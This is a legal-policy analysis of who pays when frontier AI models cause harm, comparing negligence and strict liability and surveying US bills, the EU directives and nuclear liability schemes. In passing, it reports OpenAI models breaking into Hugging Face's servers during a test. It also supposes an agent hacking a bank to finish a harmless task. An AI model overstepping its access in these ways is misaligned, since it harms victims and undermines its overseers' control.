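Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them. In a 1985 case about a gun manufacturer, the Oregon Supreme Court said the danger had to be part of the activity itself and could not come from improper use. The Third Restatement takes the same view of gun sales. It also requires that the risk remain when everyone takes reasonable care. That weighs against holding a developer strictly liable when a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, because the criminal is not taking care.

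This makes the category a better fit for what a developer does with its own model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, OpenAI had not sold them to anyone, and no outside criminal was directing them. A hosted model is a harder case, because customers use it but the developer keeps the weights. A developer that releases the weights looks much more like a seller that no longer controls its product. Courts that followed this logic could apply strict liability to hosted models, which the developer can still control, but not to downloaded ones.

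Common usage is another obstacle, and it may grow. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies learn to build them. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open models would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. A plaintiff could reply that only a handful of firms train frontier models, however many people use them. The outcome may depend on whether a court defines the activity as training frontier models or as using AI.

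Ramakrishnan expects almost every court to reject a rule that held developers liable for all misuse, including the crimes of a thief who had learned programming from a model. Even under negligence, courts often limit a seller's responsibility for what customers do. For instance, they have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers have valid driving licences.

Supporters can meet this objection by limiting strict liability to exceptionally dangerous capabilities, but someone must then decide which capabilities count. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to decide is to ask how much risk a capability creates and what justifies releasing it, which is already the negligence inquiry. This argument shows that strict liability and negligence overlap, but it does not show that a boundary is impossible. A California statute on frontier models defines catastrophic risk to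 include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a court could start from a similar definition. Negligence would still have to govern injuries outside the boundary.

### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

Weil argues for strict liability partly because he thinks negligence law cannot cover some AI failures. If nobody could have prevented a model's failure, he writes in the July 2026 manuscript, a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have declined to release the model. He sees no firm legal line between carelessness in how someone does a dangerous thing and carelessness in deciding to do it.

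Besides the Pennsylvania drug decision, Ramakrishnan relies on *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball outside the ground. Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. American jury instructions are similarly broad. In California, the judge tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, without separating the level of care from the choice of activity. Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer would invite punitive damages if it admitted releasing a dangerous model whose behaviour it could not control.

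He found no AI case in which a developer argued in its defence that the dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. But there have been few AI cases, and most concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence. Developers had obvious precautions to point to in those cases, so their choice of defence is weak evidence of how a court would treat a failure that no known precaution could stop.

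Other authorities are less favourable to Ramakrishnan's view. Under the Third Restatement, a judge may dismiss a claim that manufacturing a product was itself negligent, because such a claim affects many people besides the two parties. In products liability cases, courts rarely find a product defective when no safer design exists, unless it has very little social value. A general-purpose model with millions of satisfied users would have more value than that. The claimant in *Bolton v. Stone* lost because the chance of a cricket ball hitting anyone was so small.

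Ramakrishnan therefore seems right that negligence *can* cover a decision to release, and Weil's statement of its limits is too broad. But a narrower version of Weil's argument holds. Under negligence, a victim recovers nothing if the jury thinks the model's benefits justified releasing it despite a small chance of serious damage. If the jury thinks the release was unjustified, she can win under negligence or strict liability, but only negligence requires her to persuade the jury that the release as a whole was unjustified.

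A plaintiff must also show that the injury was foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will make, and a user cannot predict which series of steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that courts should ask only whether that general kind of failure was foreseeable. Weil has likewise considered a broad definition of foreseeability. Yao accepts that a general approach can establish the developer's duty, but finds it less helpful for dividing blame among the developer, the user and others. Strict liability would not remove the issue entirely, since section 20 also requires a foreseeable risk.

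### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

Suppose a developer skips a week of safety testing, and its model later gives a woman advice that injures her. To win a negligence claim, she must prove that a careful developer would have done the tests, that the advice caused her injury, and that the tests would have prevented it, for example by revealing the flaw and leading the developer to fix it. Weil argues that the last point will often be too hard to prove, because nobody can trace the connection through a model's weights.

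Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed this requirement. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have followed a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court went further, saying that if an act was negligent because it made a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 shipping case, a sailor fell overboard and was last seen over five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The captain decided not to search. The court ordered full damages, even though nobody could prove that a search would have saved the man.

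Judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Juries make this easier because they usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict. The woman in the example would therefore have a reasonable chance of reaching a jury, but the uncertainty would lower the settlement she could expect.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove what the missing tests would have found, but she would still have to prove that the model caused her injury. Ramakrishnan suggests, while calling the point speculative, that judges might demand stronger evidence of causation if they no longer had proof of carelessness to reassure them.

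### What products liability leaves out

Even if every state treated models as products, products liability would apply only when a firm sold or otherwise commercially distributed one. Ramakrishnan describes several cases outside it:

- An employee steals poorly guarded weights and uses them to kill people.
- A foreign adversary intercepts weights on their way to a government laboratory for testing.
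- A developer gives an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester's staff are trustworthy.
- A developer uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent, and the model encourages a delusional man to attack his brother.

Negligence can apply to all of these. Whether products liability applies to an open release depends on the developer's commercial motive. If the developer gives the weights away to promote its other products, a court might call that commercial distribution. If it has no commercial motive, products liability almost certainly does not apply.

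Courts could extend strict liability to non-commercial releases of models, as some have already done for leased goods. But products liability usually covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who downloaded the model and put it in a free app might then also be liable for its defects.

The doctrine helps plaintiffs where it applies. Under one California test, a plaintiff must show that the product's design was a substantial factor in her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But a model's harmful tendencies may not come from anything its developer designed. Training produces the weights automatically, and the real complaint may be that the developer did too little testing or that its staff missed signs of misuse. Ramakrishnan thinks that asking jurors about an "alternative design" would distract them from these issues.

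Another common test is whether the product was as safe as a consumer would expect. This can disadvantage injured people who did not use the product themselves. In a 1998 case, people injured by a bomb made from fertiliser sued the manufacturer. A federal appeals court rejected their claim partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Victims of a terrorist who used an AI model could face the same argument if the model had worked as its ordinary users wanted.

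### Losses without physical injury

Both negligence and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities mainly protect people from bodily injury and property damage. They offer much less protection to someone who loses only money or suffers only emotional distress. The leading American example is *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 case in which accountants carelessly prepared a misleading report. A lender that relied on the report lost money but could not recover for negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants.

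AI agents could cause many losses of this kind. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A contract may settle some disputes like this, but a stranger defrauded by an agent has no contract with the agent's developer. Ramakrishnan finds a similar gap when a chatbot behaves sexually towards a child and causes severe distress without physical injury.

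One solution would be to hold a developer vicariously liable for its model's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. The developer's liability would be strict. Ramakrishnan objects that this directs attention to the wrong party, the model. Suppose a developer gives its model an unreliable database, and the model relies on it to tell a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe. The model may have used the database sensibly, but the developer was careless to supply it. He also doubts that a model still acts for its developer after someone else has downloaded it.

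He would instead widen the developer's duty under negligence. A developer would have to take reasonable care not to release a model whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The defrauded stranger could then sue, but would still need to prove that the developer was careless.

### When a malfunction is enough

To make that proof easier, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine that builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under this old rule, if a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody saw what happened. Similarly, a plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take her case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness.

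Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests that it could be behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's specific intentions. Courts could also leave the term undefined at first, as they did with "defect" in the early years of products liability. He also offers a stronger version of the doctrine, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had probably taken reasonable care.

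For the worst failures, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, this comes close to strict liability, especially under the stronger version. Legal scholars have noticed a similar overlap in ordinary product cases, where many decisions that appear to impose strict liability for a dangerous design could also have rested on an inference of negligence.

Negligence and strict liability lead to different results when a model makes an understandable mistake. Suppose a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient dies. The chatbot has not clearly malfunctioned, so the family would need other evidence of negligence. If developers were strictly liable for every harmful answer, the family would need to prove only that the answer caused the death.

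The rules can also differ after an obvious malfunction. Suppose an agent that its developer has tested extensively breaks into a bank to complete a harmless task. The malfunction doctrine lets the bank take its case to a jury, but the developer can present its test results and argue that it did everything a careful company would do. If the jury agrees, and also accepts that releasing the agent was reasonable, the bank receives nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay. Weil is concerned about this kind of unpreventable failure.

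## Who would pay under the laws and bills now written

Courts have not settled who pays when a frontier model causes serious harm, and legislators have begun to write their own rules. Some drafts would make developers pay however careful they were. Others would hold them liable only for a defect or missing safeguards, and a few would protect developers that disclose information or obtain a certificate.

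### A criminal attack on a hospital group

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a frontier model and offers it as a hosted service. A small firm fine-tunes the model to find and repair flaws in computer networks. A software company builds the fine-tuned model into an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, and sells subscriptions. A criminal subscribes and uses the agent to break into a hospital group's network, where it destroys servers and records. Nobody is hurt and backup systems keep the hospitals running, but the loss is $400 million. The criminal has no money, so the hospital group sues the three companies. In a second version of the case, the damage is wider and the loss is $1.4 billion.

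In most American states the hospital group would have to prove negligence. It might argue that the developer never tested the model's hacking skill, that the fine-tuner weakened the safeguards, or that the software company sold subscriptions without checking its customers. If all three took reasonable care, the hospital group bears the loss, however large. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents show how careful a company must be with an AI agent.

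Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not impose strict liability, according to Mondaq, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault. It would make little difference to the hospital group, since a human criminal directed the attack.

Contracts can then shift costs from one company to another. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms cannot bind the hospital group, which did not sign them. But if the fine-tuner or the software company has agreed to indemnify the developer (cover its losses), a small firm may have to pay for a judgment against a much larger one.

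### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would apply strict liability most directly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026. It is a model bill for state legislatures and has no legal force unless one enacts it.

The Act would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, but the developer would be strictly liable only for catastrophic harm. Any one of four results would qualify:

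- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of more than $1 billion in total over any 12 months

The $400 million attack meets none of these conditions, so the hospital group would still have to prove negligence. The $1.4 billion attack meets the last one, so the developer would owe the full amount, even if its testing and safeguards were excellent, provided the hospital group proves that the model caused the damage. The developer might argue that the criminal caused it. The Act does not mention this defence, but it does rule out the argument that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

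The two sides would dispute how much of the loss counts as property damage. Ruined servers clearly do, but lost revenue and the cost of cancelled operations may not. If the developer persuades the court that $400 million of the $1.4 billion is not property damage, the remainder no longer exceeds $1 billion and strict liability does not apply. In the smaller case, the hospital group would probably argue that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure, a category with no minimum loss. It might also add its loss to the damage the same model did elsewhere that year. Read literally, the 12-month rule could even make 1,100 unrelated attacks costing $1 million each count as a catastrophe, and the text does not make clear whether each victim could then sue.

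The jump in liability at $1 billion also distorts the developer's incentives. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1.4 billion attack, so the developer's expected liability is $14 million. A safeguard that would limit the damage to $900 million reduces expected harm by $5 million but saves the developer all $14 million. A second safeguard that would limit the damage to $100 million reduces expected harm by another $8 million but saves the developer nothing under the Act. Negligence law would give the developer some reason to add the second safeguard, but only as much as it does today.

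The ARCH Act's high threshold also has an advantage. It leaves ordinary misuse to negligence law, unless courts add many small losses together. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability would make developers suppress useful skills.

One of the Future of Life Institute's arguments supports the threshold better than the other. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that no victim or insurer can absorb a catastrophe, which is a reason to single out the largest losses. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence because the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories, but that applies equally to a hospital group that has lost $400 million, a loss below the threshold.

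An earlier proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), would have applied strict liability to the most advanced general-purpose systems. For a middle tier of somewhat less capable systems, it would have presumed the developer negligent unless the developer proved otherwise. The tiers depended on what a system could do, not on how much damage it had done.

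### Why the fine-tuner owes nothing under the Act

Only a "frontier AI developer" can be liable under the ARCH Act. To count as one, a company must have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and must develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The threshold is in brackets, so a legislature could choose another. The definition also includes companies that manage such a developer's AI work from day to day, but not passive investors.

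A small firm that fine-tunes an existing model uses only a tiny fraction of that computation. The Act makes everyone in the "chain of development" liable, but the chain includes only frontier AI developers. A small fine-tuner is therefore never part of it, although the Act's description of the chain mentions material fine-tuning. This holds even if the firm deliberately removed the safeguard that would have stopped the attack. The hospital group could still sue the firm for negligence, though the firm may have little money.

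The Act also exempts deployers, distributors, cloud providers, end users and universities, unless the frontier developer controls them. The software company therefore owes nothing under the Act. The institute defends the exemption by arguing that these firms can do little to test or repair the underlying model. That argument is good for a shop that adds a chatbot to its website, but it is weak for a firm that retrains a model to find security flaws.

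If the chain includes several frontier developers, they are jointly and severally liable. Suppose a second large developer had trained the model extensively before the fine-tuner received it. The hospital group could collect the full $1.4 billion from either developer. If the original developer paid and a court found it responsible for 60% of the harm, it could claim the other $560 million from the second developer. If the chain includes only one frontier developer, that developer bears the full cost. The Act does not require insurance, and an uninsured developer with $600 million in assets would leave at least $800 million unpaid.

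The Act voids any contract that makes another company indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. In the $1.4 billion case, the developer could not make the fine-tuner or the software company cover the judgment. In the $400 million case, any liability comes from ordinary negligence law, so the Act leaves the indemnity in force. The small fine-tuner could therefore be ruined by the smaller attack, even though it could owe nothing after the larger one.

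### Downloaded weights

Under a separate clause, a developer that releases its model's weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or of any model derived from them, in the five years after the release. If the developer released the weights on 1 March 2027 and the fine-tuner adapted them, the clause would cover an attack in February 2032 but not one in April 2032. The victim would have six years from discovering the injury to sue.

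The hospital group would probably pass this test, because a criminal's use of a capable model for hacking is easy to foresee. A claim based on an unusual failure might not pass. The Act's general rule has neither this test nor the five-year limit, and the text does not specify how the two rules fit together. If courts treat the open-weight clause as the only rule for downloaded models, a developer will face less liability for weights it can never recall than for a hosted model it can switch off. If they apply the clause alongside the general rule, it adds very little.

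### Bills that treat AI as a product

The Future of Life Institute's companion model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no $1 billion threshold, so the hospital group would have a claim after either attack. But it would have to show that the model was defective. A court would consider, among other things, whether the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities, whether its safeguards could withstand attempts to evade them, and whether people could monitor and stop it. This is close to judging whether the developer was careful.

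If the model was defective, the fine-tuner and the software company could also be liable for the full loss, provided their own acts contributed to it. The developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this alteration caused the harm. The fine-tuner would then take the developer's place as the manufacturer. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration. The bill also requires developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court may presume that any missing records would have counted against the developer.

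The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would create a federal claim for harm from AI products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a developer could be liable for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty, or under strict liability. To prove a defective design, the hospital group would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, such as a version that refused to attack outside networks. The group could also rely on circumstantial evidence if this kind of harm ordinarily results from a defect.

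The small fine-tuner is more exposed to liability under the AI LEAD Act than under the ARCH Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product, with no minimum amount of computation. The software company can ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the company misused the product or modified it without permission. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. It would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains, so a state could still protect victims more strongly.

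Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would go further in some respects. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes the bill as allowing claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, covering financial loss as well as injury and property damage. The coverage of financial loss would help the hospital group recover lost revenue. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the group would not have to show that a better one existed. A deployer that substantially modifies a product would count as a developer, and the deployer and developer would be jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. Blackburn released the text as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026 and had not formally introduced it by 24 March.

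New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 has the broadest strict liability rule of these texts but would do little for the hospital group. A chatbot's provider would have to compensate users for any injury the chatbot caused them, however careful the provider had been and whether or not they had a contract. "Provider" includes anyone who makes a chatbot available, which could cover the developer, the fine-tuner, the software company and a shop with a customer-service bot. But the provider would owe this duty only to users, and the hospital group was not using the agent that attacked it. The bill would also classify chatbots as products, so the hospital group might bring an ordinary products liability claim, but current New Jersey law requires a defect for such claims.

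If a nurse instead followed a chatbot's wrong advice about cleaning chemicals and burned her hands, A5607 would make the chatbot's providers pay. The ARCH Act would not apply, because her injury is far from catastrophic. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) reports that a committee approved the bill on 19 October 2026 and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Neither house had passed it by 10 November.

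### Bills about AI agents

Hawley has also proposed a law on hacking by AI agents, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. As MeriTalk describes it, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. These conditions make the bill narrower than the principle Hawley states in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability.

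After either attack, the hospital group's case against the developer would therefore depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. If they were, the developer would owe nothing, even for $1.4 billion in harm. The software company might count as an operator because it ran the service, but the hospital group would have to show recklessness, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. The bill's main additions to existing negligence law are criminal penalties and lawsuits by state and federal attorneys general to stop the conduct. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright wrote that its effects depended on enactment.

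On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a House discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm. The hospital group is such a third party. The draft is not necessarily a strict liability bill, because a legislature can also make lawsuits easier through a presumption of negligence or a clear right to sue. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, notes that the draft is separate from a framework for catastrophic AI risks that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released the same day.

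Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Their chances may improve in the next Congress. The Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

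A federal law could also restrict what states do. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposal that would block, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. States would keep their rules on how people use AI and their general consumer protection laws. Because the ARCH Act declares development and training abnormally dangerous, a developer could argue that the federal law would block the Act. A state could reply that the Act regulates nothing before deployment and only compensates victims afterwards.

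### Protection in return for disclosure or certification

Other proposals offer developers relief from liability if they meet certain conditions. Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers from lawsuits over "critical harms" if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include death or serious injury to 100 or more people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

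The threshold is almost the same as in the ARCH Act, but its effect is the opposite. After the $400 million attack, the hospital group could sue the developer for negligence as usual. After the $1.4 billion attack, a developer that had published its reports would owe nothing unless it had been at least reckless. Otherwise, the hospital group would have to seek compensation from the fine-tuner and the software company, which the protection for frontier developers would not clearly cover. The developer would also be the one arguing that the loss exceeded $1 billion, while the hospital group would argue that it did not.

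Supporters of this design can argue that it rewards disclosure, which liability alone may discourage. But it gives developers the most protection for the disasters they already have too little reason to prevent. Publishing a report also does not show that the safeguards it describes work.

Dean Ball, who writes the Hyperdimensional newsletter, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments authorise private bodies to set standards and certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Both versions of the hospital attack involve customer misuse, so a certified developer would owe nothing in either case. Ball expects private bodies to keep up with the technology better than an agency could. The risk is that developers will choose the most lenient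 certifier, and the main check on this is the government's power to withdraw a certifier's authority. Ball's separate *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* combines transparency duties with a three-year national "learning period" and would reinforce the common law.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would similarly have let the state's attorney general approve private certifying bodies and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Legislators later rewrote the bill, and certification would defeat the hospital group's claim only if the final text kept that defence. If it did not, a developer could still offer its certificate as evidence of reasonable care, though the jury could disagree.

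The federal RISE Act, also proposed in 2025, would protect developers from liability if they publish information about their models' training data and evaluation, but only when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use the product in their work. The Act would not affect the hospital case, because a criminal is not such a user. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports a criticism from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a company can accept the liability and keep its information secret. It may be most tempted to do so when the information is alarming. The same problem applies to any law that offers protection in return for voluntary disclosure.

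### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept negligence, or fault, as the basis for claims but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the harmful output. Both individuals and businesses could have used these rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

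The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive and expressly covers software, whether sold on a device or provided over the internet. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. It does not cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

The hospital group could not claim under the directive for either version of its loss. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. The group would have to rely on national law, which in Germany, for example, generally requires intent or negligence. The withdrawn directive would have helped it with that kind of claim.

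A patient could use the new directive if the attack had injured her, say by shutting down a ventilator. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused her injury. Three rules would help her:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
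- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the injury is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes what she could not prove.

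The companies can rebut each presumption. The malfunction rule might not help her, because an agent that breaks into a network on a criminal's orders is doing what its user asked. She would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect an agent to refuse such orders. If she succeeds, the crime does not reduce the companies' liability to her.

The software company would be liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. The developer would also be liable if its model was the defective component, and the fine-tuner could be liable for its own component or for a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control. The patient could recover full compensation from any liable company. The directive allows the software company to waive in advance its right to recover that payment from a small software supplier, so the fine-tuner might not have to reimburse it.

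Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, but it falls short of full strict liability because the product must be defective and several defences remain. A company can avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, that the defect results from complying with a legal requirement, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer could use this last defence for behaviour that no known test would have revealed, which is the kind of failure Weil most wants strict liability to cover. Member states may remove this defence if they meet certain conditions. The directive does not cap damages, unlike many countries' liability rules for nuclear accidents.

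### Who pays for the hospital attack

| Law or proposal | Status in November 2026 | Loss of $400 million | Loss of $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US negligence law | In force | Any of the three companies that was careless; otherwise the hospital group | The same |
| ARCH Act | Model bill | As under existing law | The developer, even if it was careful |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | If the model was defective, the developer and any other company that contributed | The same |
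| New Jersey A5607 | In committee; neither house has passed it | Nobody under its strict rule, because the hospital group was not a user | The same |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025; not enacted | The developer if its product was defective, and the fine-tuner if it substantially modified the model | The same |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, released in March 2026 | The developer, jointly with a company that substantially modified the model and contributed to the harm | The same |
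| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026; not enacted | The developer if it lacked reasonable safeguards, and an operator if it was reckless | The same |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, released in October 2026 | The developer, if the hospital group wins a claim that the draft aims to make easier | The same |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposed in 2026 | As under existing law | Not the developer, if it published its reports and was not reckless; otherwise as under existing law |
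| Ball's private governance plan | Academic proposal | Not a certified developer; the other companies if they were careless, or else the hospital group | The same |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Since rewritten | Not a certified developer; the other companies if they were careless, or else the hospital group | The same |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Nobody under the directive; the hospital group must use national law | The same |
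| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | A company at fault, with some help in proving causation | The same |

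## What similar rules did in other dangerous industries

No bill that would make AI developers strictly liable has become law, so nobody can yet observe how developers respond to such a law. But governments have applied similar rules to nuclear reactors, chemical plants, oil wells and vaccines. Some of the evidence from these industries comes from historical accounts. The rest comes from natural experiments, in which a law or court ruling changed the rules for some firms but not others.

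### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when many people believed utilities would never build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Act directs claims for a radioactive release to the reactor's owner, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, so its liability is close to strict.

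According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the owners' payments provide about $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge can raise the total to $16.3 billion.

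Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the country's reactors share the remaining $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims might wait just over four years for the full amount.

The industry's liability ends at the cap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes the government as the third layer, but the Act sets aside no money for this. Congress would have to decide whether to pay and where to find the funds. The Paris Convention, a European treaty, specifies where the money comes from. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national level and €300 million from a fund that member states back jointly.

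No American accident has needed the second layer. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

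Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, leaving victims or taxpayers to cover over $42 billion. Supporters answer that the scheme guarantees money that victims might not get from an ordinary lawsuit, or might get much later. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that the government has made a modest profit from the scheme. That is weak evidence against the critics, because a government that collects fees and has never had to pay for a disaster will profit even if the fees are far too low.

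The record also can't show whether the Act made reactors safer. Every commercial reactor operates under it, so there is no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects all of them too, so any effect of the Act is hard to separate from the effect of regulation.

*Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI. Critics of the analogy have pointed out that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, physical constraints and discrete catastrophes, and the paper replies that its comparison is with civilian power. That only partly answers the critics, because a civilian reactor also stays in one place and a severe release is hard to miss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, by contrast, expects disputes over what would count as an AI incident. The reactor owners' $15 billion pool would also be harder for AI developers to copy. Five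 developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million, and they would have to pay $3 billion each to match the pool.

### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear scheme to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A legislature might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or the damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would have strict, limited and exclusive liability and would have to carry insurance.

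Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer. If the $1.4 billion hospital attack qualified, the fine-tuner and the software company would owe nothing, even if they had been careless. The ARCH Act, by contrast, preserves negligence claims against them. Trout accepts their exemption because exclusive liability reduces litigation and the total risk that insurers carry, so insurers can offer the developer more cover at a lower price.

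He defends the cap mainly by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so compulsory insurance up to a high cap puts more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance. The cap reduces the amount at stake only for a developer that could pay more than the cap.

Trout also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less. Shavell and Weil want liability to limit activity as well as encourage care, so for them that would be a reason to raise the cap. Trout answers that frontier AI may bring large benefits to outsiders, which justifies keeping premiums affordable. Whether his cap is an unjustified subsidy depends on the size of those benefits, which nobody has measured.

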